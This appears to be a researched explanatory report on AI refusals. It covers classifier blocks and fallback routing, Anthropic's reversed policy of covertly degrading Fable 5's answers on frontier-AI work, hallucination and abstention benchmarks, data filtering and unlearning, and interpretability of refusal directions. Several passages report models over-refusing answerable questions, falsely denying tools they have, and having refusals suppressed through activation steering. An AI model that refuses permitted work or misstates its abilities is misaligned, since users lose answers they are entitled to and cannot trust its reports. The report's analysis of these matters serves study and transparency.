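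### How a classifier comes to block a harmless question

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announces two versions of one model, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. The two have the same parameters but different safeguards around them. So when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, that isn't evidence that the model lacks the answer.

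A typical classifier gives each request a score, which a developer can treat as the probability *p* that the request is dangerous, and the system blocks everything above a threshold. The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *M* be the cost of letting a dangerous request through and *F* the cost of stopping a harmless one. Letting a request through costs *pM* on average and stopping it costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so stopping it is cheaper whenever

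*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If letting a harmful request through is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is a 0.1% chance of harm, so the system should stop a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

Misuse is rare, which adds to the effect. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks are false alarms. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any classifier that looks for something rare, so a person who runs into a block has probably asked nothing dangerous.

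A false alarm does less harm when the request is passed to a weaker model than when it is refused, because the user still gets an answer. By the same formula, this justifies a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

### Restrictions set by the company that runs the app

Suppose an airline builds a support assistant on a general model and instructs it in the system prompt to discuss only travel. When a customer asks for help with a job application, the model writes a polite refusal because the airline decided to exclude other topics.

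This sort of restriction is harder to detect than a classifier's block. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* separates three kinds of refusal by their form. A response blocked by a classifier carries a special label. A request that fails an initial check, such as a copyright check, produces an error code. A refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text. The airline's refusal is of this last kind, so nothing in the response distinguishes it from one that comes from safety training. The customer normally can't see the system prompt either. Under *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, but it may not be able to give the reason.

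Anthropic itself operates the Claude apps. The system prompt change that improved how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled discussions of suicide applied to claude.ai, and another company's product built on the same model would not automatically include it.

### What Anthropic's software reports

Developers reach a model through an API, which lets their programs send requests and receive replies. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1, with classifiers that can decline a request. When a classifier declines one, the API returns a normal response rather than an error. The response's stop reason field, which records why the output ended, is set to "refusal", and a second field usually names a category.

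| Category | Why the classifier stopped the request | Charge if it stopped before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | It could enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | It could enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | It could help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | It asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
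| general_harms | It falls under another part of the usage policy | No |
| null (empty) | It matches no named category | No |

Anthropic bills for blocked requests to discourage large-scale probing of its safeguards, but only in categories where it had measured few false alarms as of September 2026. That suggests the cyber and general_harms classifiers block harmless requests more often. For every named category except reasoning_extraction, the company warns that legitimate work can trigger a block. The empty category is a permanent value that won't be filled in later, so a developer may know that a classifier stopped a request but never learn what the classifier was meant to detect.

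A classifier can block a reply before the model has produced any text or partway through. If the block comes partway through, a user watching the text appear may see it break off, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the incomplete text. Replies can also break off for other reasons, such as a length limit, and developers can tell the cause from the stop reason. If the flagged exchange stays in the conversation, later requests will keep being refused, so a harmless follow-up may fail because of something the user asked earlier.

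### When another model answers

By default, the API stops at the block. Developers can turn on fallback, which sends the declined request to a second model, either one that Anthropic recommends for the category or one from a list of up to three that the developer supplies. The response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker wherever the model changes. If the block comes partway through a reply that is already on the screen, the second model continues from the partial text.

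Anthropic recommends no fallback model for some categories, so those refusals stand. A refusal also stands if the fallback model is overloaded. In that case, the classifier stopped the first attempt, but the user got no answer because of a shortage of capacity.

After a fallback, the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model served the conversation and sends later turns straight to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and says it avoids repeated attempts that a classifier would predictably decline. These later turns carry no fallback marker, because no model declined them. Someone who asks one flagged question about computer security and then asks for help with a poem may get the poem from the weaker model. The developer's program can detect this from the model's name and the usage record, but not from the marker alone.

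Most of these details reach developers, not the people who use their products. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the Claude web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send a flagged request to another model and tell the user which model handled it. Other companies decide what to show their users. Anthropic advises them to write friendly refusal messages and to set up a second model so that users don't see a refusal. That may well be better for users, who get an answer, but they won't know the model changed unless the developer tells them.

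| What happened | What the developer's program receives | What a user of another company's product sees |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier block, no fallback | Stop reason "refusal", usually with a category | Whatever message the developer wrote |
| Classifier block, then fallback | An answer, the second model's name and a marker | An answer, perhaps with a notice |
| Later turn sent straight to the second model | An answer and the second model's name, no marker | An answer, perhaps with a notice |
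| Request fails an initial check | An error code | Whatever message the developer wrote |
| Model declines, from training or on the operator's instructions | Ordinary text | The model's own refusal |

OpenAI and Google give developers similar signals under other names. In the versions both companies documented in 2025, OpenAI's API returned the finish reason "content_filter" when a filter removed content. Google's Gemini API gave a block reason when it rejected the user's prompt, and a finish reason such as "SAFETY" when it stopped a reply. Companies also use the word "refusal" differently. Anthropic's stop reason "refusal" marks a classifier's decision, while OpenAI's "refusal" field held a refusal that the model itself wrote. Like Anthropic's signals, these go to a program, and each app's designers decide whether a person sees them.

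### Asking for the model's reasoning

Anthropic's list includes a category, reasoning_extraction, that affects anyone trying to find out why a model behaved as it did. Asking the model to reproduce its intermediate reasoning in the reply, verbatim or in full, can trigger this block. Users can still ask the model to justify its answer briefly, point to what supports it, or list the steps it carried out. Developers can also have the API return a summary of the reasoning separately.

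In his Interconnects essay *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert gives a likely motive for such protection. He assumes that written-out reasoning is unusually effective for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A competitor who collected enough of it could copy some of the original model's abilities.

A developer can trigger this block by accident. According to Anthropic, the words that trigger it may be in the system prompt or a tool description, for example an instruction to fill in a "reasoning" section before every answer. A person using that product could ask an ordinary cooking question and get a non-answer, and rewording the question wouldn't help because the cause lies elsewhere.

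### The visible safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported from early data that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also said that it had made the safeguards broader than it would have liked in order to release the model quickly, and that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

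Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and triggered a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal reply. The downgrade was a false alarm about danger, but the classifier had identified the subject correctly. Anthropic had chosen to restrict nearly the whole subject for a while, including questions that any school biology course would cover.

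Anthropic disabled both models on 12 June after the United States government issued an export control order, and complaints resumed when Fable 5 came back at the start of July. NDTV Profit (2026) collected posts from users whose questions about mitochondria, or how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, had set off the safeguards. The outlet described these as refusals, but the user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer, along with a notice that "Fable's safeguards flagged this message" and that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now". This is how a fallback appears in the app, and it is different from a refusal.

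Fallback measurably lowers performance. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a classifier stepped in and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If the whole loss came from those attempts, they scored about 18 points lower than they would have without the switch. That is much more than the 5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% on its own. The flagged tasks may have been especially hard for Opus 4.8, or changing models midway may hurt performance, and with so few tasks some of the difference may be chance. Anyone who saw only the two scores would conclude that Fable 5's underlying model is slightly worse at programming.

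### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic's 319-page system card for Fable 5 described a further safeguard that users would not see. It applied to requests aimed at building frontier language models, such as designing specialised AI chips or systems that spread training across many machines. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests rather than hand them over to another model, but the safeguard would "limit effectiveness" by one of several methods. Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

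Anthropic gave three examples of ways to deliberately make Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user, which is called hidden degradation. The first was modifying the prompt, so that the model works from a different text than the one the user wrote. The second was steering the model's internal activity. The third was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour by training a small set of added or selected parameters instead of the whole model.

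Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the measure would have affected around 30% or more of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would lower the share, but its effects would not have been rare for a laboratory that builds language models.

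Some press accounts misdescribed the hidden safeguard. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that it applied to suspected distillation, but the original card contrasts it with the distillation safeguards, which were visible from the start. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described a silent switch to a less capable model, which the original card also ruled out. The current card's description of the safeguards covers only the visible version, but a later passage on the model's welfare still records that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

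### The reasons for hiding it, and the objections

Anthropic said it restricted this work because the work might speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but lack similar safeguards. The company's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. In a statement to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic also cited national security, saying foreign adversaries could use the model to optimise their own AI chips.

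Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the safeguard, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

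This argument has some merit, because a determined user can learn from every visible block which wording triggered it. But secrecy also makes the claim about false positives harder to check, because a person whose harmless request got a weakened answer would have no reason to report it.

One of the critics' two objections was to the secrecy. Lambert, in Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic had the right to block cybersecurity and biology requests openly, and asked why AI research did not get the same kind of classifier. In his view, a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned AI". In a post reproduced by WinBuzzer, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the measure could silently damage all sorts of work, including his own.

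Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would run into the limits. Ball also thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

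Anthropic changed the policy on the evening of 10 June, the day after the launch. It said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, with a reason given to developers using the API. This answered the first objection but not the second. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert, in a note added to his essay, credited the company with acting quickly but thought the change had not fully restored trust.

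The company told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. By September, Anthropic's own measurements showed few false positives in some categories, including frontier_llm. If those measurements are right, the visible safeguard didn't need to be as blunt as was assumed in the original argument, although showing this took some months of work.

### Why hidden degradation looks like a lack of skill

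Suppose an engineer had asked Fable 5, on launch day, to design software for training a model across thousands of chips, and got back a design that ran slowly and contained a mistake. The task may have been too hard for the model, the prompt may have been vague, or the model may have done badly on that attempt and would do better on the next. The safeguard could also have been the cause, but nothing would have shown this, because the reply would have come from Fable 5 under its own name, with no notice.

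Trying the model on other tasks would probably have misled the engineer further. Anthropic had designed the measure not to affect the vast majority of coding work, so Fable 5 would have done well on ordinary programming and poorly on this one subject. A genuine gap in skill looks the same, and the narrower a hidden safeguard's target, the more its effects resemble such a gap.

This counts as a refusal because lifting the rule alone would have produced an answer, but it was Anthropic that refused, not the model. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which suggests that the altered model was less able while the alteration lasted. It could have been trying its best, and if the engineer had asked, it could then have truthfully said that it was not holding back.

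Researchers who measure what models can do have the same problem on a larger scale. A test of Fable 5's ability to build training systems would have returned a low score, which they could have published as a finding about the model. The critics quoted here depended on Anthropic to disclose the measure, since none of them had noticed a weakened answer. They had read about it in the system card, and it was in force for a few days at most, so the episode provides no evidence about how often users would detect such a measure unaided.

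Visible fallback reveals only safeguards that act from outside the model. The frontier_llm category covers the classifier, and a developer can see each time it intervenes. The limits on AI-building abilities that Anthropic described in November were trained into Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Such a limit can weaken an answer without any classifier acting, so the API would have nothing to report.

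## What does a genuine limit look like?

Even without guardrails, a chatbot has gaps in what it knows. Its training text stopped at some date, left out most of the world's small facts, and contained nothing about most of the people who use it. A genuine limit like this can be hard to recognise because a model often fills the gap with a plausible guess, which can look exactly like an ordinary answer.

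### Five kinds of limit

The most familiar limit is the training cutoff, the date when the training data end. Suppose the data end in March and a country changes its prime minister in May. A user who asks in June who holds the office will probably get the previous holder's name. The model may also be unreliable about the last few months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years afterward and it has seen relatively little text about the most recent ones.

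Many older facts appear too rarely in the training text for a model to learn them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation. Models seldom make such mistakes about Einstein, whose birthday appears in the training text many times.

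A model can't answer some questions without information from the user, such as how many days of holiday they have left this year. More training wouldn't help, because only the user and their employer have the number, and it was never in any text that a developer could collect. A good reply asks for the yearly allowance and the days already taken, rather than quoting the legal minimum as if it were the user's own entitlement.

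A missing tool limits what a chatbot can do, and sometimes what information it has. A model has no clock, so it can't tell the time unless the product supplies it. If someone asks for a reminder at six o'clock and the product has no reminder function, the model may still write "I'll remind you at six", because it can write that sentence without a working tool, but no reminder will arrive.

Finally, a task may be beyond the model's skill. Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other chatbots in May 2025 gave answers as high as 7. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and correctly counted one D. The limit therefore came from how particular models worked and does not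 apply to all language models. Other tasks, such as decrypting a properly encrypted message without the key, are beyond every language model.

### Why a model guesses

During pre-training, a model learns to match its training text, and people who write about someone's birthday nearly always give a date. If a name rarely appears in that text, the model learns that a date should come next, but not which one. Kalai and colleagues use this observation to derive a lower bound on a model's error rate.

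They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A simple rule accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If the rule misjudges a share *m* of the statements, then

error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and *δ* is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their share of the training text. To derive the bound, suppose the rule wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so their total probability is at least *f*. Suppose the rule also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a fraction *g* of the training text. The model must then give rejected statements a total probability of at least *g* − *δ*. Valid statements can account for at most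 |*V*|/|*E*| of this, so the rest falls on errors. The two halves of the test count equally, so 2*m* = *f* + *g*, and adding the probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

Ordinary pre-training keeps *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could fit the training text better just by rescaling its probabilities. *m* is small for subjects that follow patterns, such as spelling, and large for subjects that don't, such as birthdays.

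For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate a model's minimum error rate from the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get roughly 20% or more of such questions wrong. The exact bound is that 20% minus *δ*, minus 2/364 (because each question has 364 wrong dates), and minus (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and *δ* = 0, the bound is about 19%.

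Whether such errors are inevitable depends on what counts as an error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises an earlier proof that no language model can match a computable source of truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program that used a list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Both claims can be true, because under the proof's definition, "I don't know" also seems to be an error whenever a right answer exists, even though it is much better for a user than a wrong date.

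Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual way of scoring models discourages it. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

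They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question, giving 1 point for a right answer, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should abstain.

This argument shows that guessing raises benchmark scores, but not how much developers train their models towards those scores. Human ratings may also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate replies often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so a reward model trained on their choices will score a plausible made-up answer higher than an admission of ignorance.

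Training a model to abstain is difficult because the right examples depend on what that model knows. Wen and colleagues describe "I don't know" examples that correct one model's mistakes, but the same examples would teach a better-informed model to deny knowing things it knows. Reinforcement learning may also make a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to when it should abstain. In OpenAI data that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pre-training and less well after reinforcement learning.

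### How often current models guess

A benchmark that penalises wrong answers shows how much models still guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with about 6,000 questions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and an abstention scores 0, so guessing helps only when a model is more than 50% sure. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero on the index, which runs from −100 to 100. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13.

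By September 2026, the highest index score on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 44, for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and an index score of 43. By the definitions given at the launch, these scores mean that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 9%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly three times out of four. It ran with fallback switched on, so another model may have answered some of the questions.

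MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the same leaderboard, at 1%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so a model that knows little can still have a low rate if it almost always abstains when it lacks the answer. Judging a model's reliability therefore requires both its accuracy and its hallucination rate.

The wording of a question also affects whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms and entities that don't exist. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what such a thing meant, but when asked whether it existed, they wrongly said it did only 16.2% of the time. A question about meaning assumes the thing exists, and the models often accepted that assumption. Rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3.

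### When the documents don't contain the answer

Many products have a model answer from supplied documents, such as search results or a company's files. The limit then lies in the documents, and the model has to notice when they don't support an answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on this. The paper calls declining in such cases "selective refusal", but this report calls it abstention.

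The test began with 100 questions that the leading models had answered correctly from a single passage. Four language models then altered the question or the passage. Some changes made the question unanswerable, for instance by giving two different revenue figures or leaving out the chief executive's name. Others left it answerable, to catch models that abstain too readily. An item went into the test only if all four models approved it. This produced 1,600 items, and the same method produced 1,506 harder ones in which each question came with several documents.

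Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on the single-passage set, at 73.0%, but only 36.1% on the multi-document set, where DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. The models noticed problems more often than these figures suggest, because a model also had to name the right type of defect. A model got no credit if it declined because information was missing when the actual problem was a contradiction. Muhamed and colleagues found that models used "missing information" as a catch-all, so a chatbot that says a document doesn't contain the answer may be wrong about the reason even when it is right to abstain.

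Some of the test items were probably faulty, since a human expert rejected 7% of those sampled from the single-passage set and 12% of those sampled from the other. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. The rise in the top AA-Omniscience score since November 2025 suggests that newer models would do better, although recalling facts and spotting defects in a document are different skills.

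Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 more tokens improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training on pairs of better and worse replies raised refusal accuracy more than imitation alone. It made refusal accuracy 3.4 times as high for the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, but no version of OLMo 2 did better than about 19%.

### Confidence and unanswerable questions

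A product could try to stop bad guesses by measuring the model's confidence and withholding any answer that falls below a threshold. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested what such a threshold can detect by giving five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Wagner measured confidence by the probabilities each model assigned to the words of its answer and by how widely it spread probability across possible first words.

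The models' confidence was a fairly good guide to whether an answer was right (scores of 0.64 to 0.84) but a poor guide to whether a question was answerable (0.54 to 0.67). Each score is the chance that confidence ranks a pair of questions in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models were generally about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones they got wrong.

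The answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and differed in vocabulary, so Wagner repeated the test with real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false assumption. These questions all looked normal, and the models' confidence separated the two kinds little better than chance, scoring between 0.50 and 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound raised the score to 0.64–0.67 for four of them, but the fifth did worse than chance. Confidence worked much better for questions about invented countries, because the model was less confident when it recognised a name as fictional.

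Instructing two models to check a question's premise made them challenge more questions without making them better at recognising false premises. Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of 120 false premises without the instruction and 74% with it, but it then also challenged 57% of the sound questions, in one case claiming that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. Both models have an internal signal that identifies false premises somewhat better than their answers do.

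These models are small, and Wagner does not claim that much larger ones have the same weakness. In models like these, a confident tone is no evidence that a question has an answer, and an objection to the question is weak evidence that the question is flawed.

### When a model denies what it can do

Models can also deny knowing things they know. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares models' answers to short factual questions in one phase with their abstentions in another.

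| Model | Abstained, of questions answered correctly | Abstained, of questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 7% | 13% |

All four models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong, but this difference was small compared with how much abstention rates varied between models. GPT-4o had answered 64% of the questions correctly, and about 57% of its abstentions were on questions it had got right. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but it's unlikely that most were.

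GPT-4o was also too cautious in the single-passage test by Muhamed and colleagues. It missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for abstention, but declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Models in that test that missed fewer unanswerable questions tended to decline more answerable ones, with a correlation of −0.78. Similarly, in *PhantomBench*, models that often abstained on invented terms also abstained relatively often on real ones. A model that readily says "I don't know" may therefore just have a low threshold for saying it.

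Training data probably also leads models to deny tools or skills they have. Von Recum and colleagues found replies such as "I cannot draw pictures" in public training data, and these are true of a text-only model. A newer model may learn the same sentence from such data, or from web pages about older chatbots, and repeat it in a product that has an image generator. Similarly, a chatbot with web search might claim that it has no access to recent news. The system prompt usually describes the available tools, but a trained habit can override it, and most users don't have that description to check the denial against.

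Such a reply is a mistaken abstention, not a refusal or the result of a genuine limit. The mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because a user who believes the reply has no reason to try again.

### Limits that developers create on purpose

Developers can create a genuine limit by removing a subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They filtered with a list of key terms and, in one version, a classifier that reviewed some of the flagged documents. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents.

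When the filtered models had to assess each possible answer separately, they scored no better than chance on the removed subject. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The gap in the models' knowledge withstood more than ten times as much further training on the subject as the best existing post-training safeguards did. The models lacked the facts but could still use them if the question came with a passage that contained the answer.

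Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with a slight loss in biology and none in more distant subjects. When asked everyday health questions, the filtered models sometimes rambled and sometimes gave coherent but false answers, such as naming cancer as a possible cause of dry lips. Models can therefore invent answers in the same way whether a gap in their knowledge is deliberate or accidental.

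Rathi and Radford then trained the models to decline medical questions. The model whose training data had all the medical words removed learned to do so about twice as reliably as a model trained on unfiltered data, and it still answered other questions. Its replies looked like refusals, but lifting the rule would not have produced good answers, because the model lacked the knowledge to give them.

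Filtering depends on labelling the training data correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the documents it was meant to remove, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Errors like these could leave unintended gaps in neighbouring subjects. The paper also describes training that steers the unwanted knowledge into a chosen group of parameters, which developers can then remove. This still works when the labels miss some of the harmful documents.

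Several leading developers report filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Someone who finds a gap in a commercial model's knowledge therefore usually can't tell whether the developer created it on purpose.

Removing knowledge from a finished model is harder. Researchers call this machine unlearning, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that most work under that name does something else. On their definition, if *D* is the training data and *F* the part to forget, unlearning succeeds when

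distance(model after unlearning, model retrained on *D* without *F*) ≤ *τ*

where *τ* is a small tolerance. The distance may compare either the models' parameters or their behaviour. Many methods instead make certain outputs less likely, scramble the model's internal processing of a subject, overwrite a fact with a different one, or train the model to reply "I don't know".

Common tests don't distinguish these methods from real removal, because they count any failure to give the expected answer as forgetting. A model that declines every question on the subject gets a perfect score, while one that had never seen the deleted text might score lower because it could work out some answers from other things it had learned.

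Evidence so far suggests that removal after training is usually incomplete. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly forgotten content came back when researchers changed the test conditions or trained the model a little further. In Rathi and Radford's comparison, models treated with a leading unlearning method needed about one-thirteenth as much medical text to regain the lost ability as models built with their most thorough form of filtering. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. In products with search or memory, the information may also survive outside the model. Xu, Du and colleagues find in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) that tests of the model alone can't establish that the information is gone from such a system.

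If developers have trained a model to say "I don't know" about a subject, that reply may be false. A model that never learned the subject could truthfully give the same reply, so readers can't tell the two cases apart from the wording alone.

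## Do the two kinds of "no" differ inside the model?

Researchers who work with open models, whose parameters anyone can download, can examine the numbers a model computes before it writes the first word, instead of relying on the wording of its reply. Their results suggest that refusing on safety grounds and abstaining for lack of knowledge overlap inside a model but aren't identical. Some studies find almost no overlap and others find that the two mostly overlap, and much of that difference seems to come from the questions researchers chose.

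### Activations, layers, directions and probes

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and passes on an updated list. These numbers, called activations, vary with the text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. The list at the last token of the prompt is especially informative because the model's reply starts from there.

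A list of 4,096 numbers can stand for a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. To find a direction for refusal, researchers usually compute

*d* = average activation on refused questions − average activation on answered questions

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

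A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a probe can sort questions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information needed to sort them, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model, for instance by adding a direction to its activations, and check whether the reply changes.

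### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in chat models' internal activations could account for their safety refusals. Adding it made models refuse harmless instructions. Open models have also been able to answer once refusal was suppressed, so safety training had not erased those answers.

Later work suggests that the refusal direction is one of several ways to control the same behaviour. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes several independent directions that affect refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in two small open models, but that different ways of calculating it produced different directions that worked about equally well.

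Refusals that follow an instruction were harder to control. Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse every request and then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even using five directions together did not reliably control these refusals. An airline's support assistant that has been told to discuss only travel also refuses because of an instruction, so its refusals may work differently inside the model from safety refusals.

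### The "can't answer" signal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a mechanism for abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They built an approximate copy of the model from about 30 million units called features, each of which becomes active for something recognisable, such as a sport or a person's name. They traced which features influenced which others, then altered those features in the original model to see whether its replies changed as predicted.

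Researchers tested a model with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, by asking which sport he plays. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". In the chat format, it responded with an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of him. Features related to sport still promoted naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and unfamiliar names strengthen them.

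When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers became active and suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues then artificially activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, and the model named a sport apparently at random, in some cases chess. When they weakened the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

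The mechanism can misfire because the model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, enough to hold back the "can't answer" signal. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. On this account, the model is most likely to invent an answer when it recognises the name but doesn't know the fact. If the recognition signal is too weak, the model could also decline questions it can answer, though the study didn't test this.

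The evidence comes from a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to change the features far more than the features vary naturally, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

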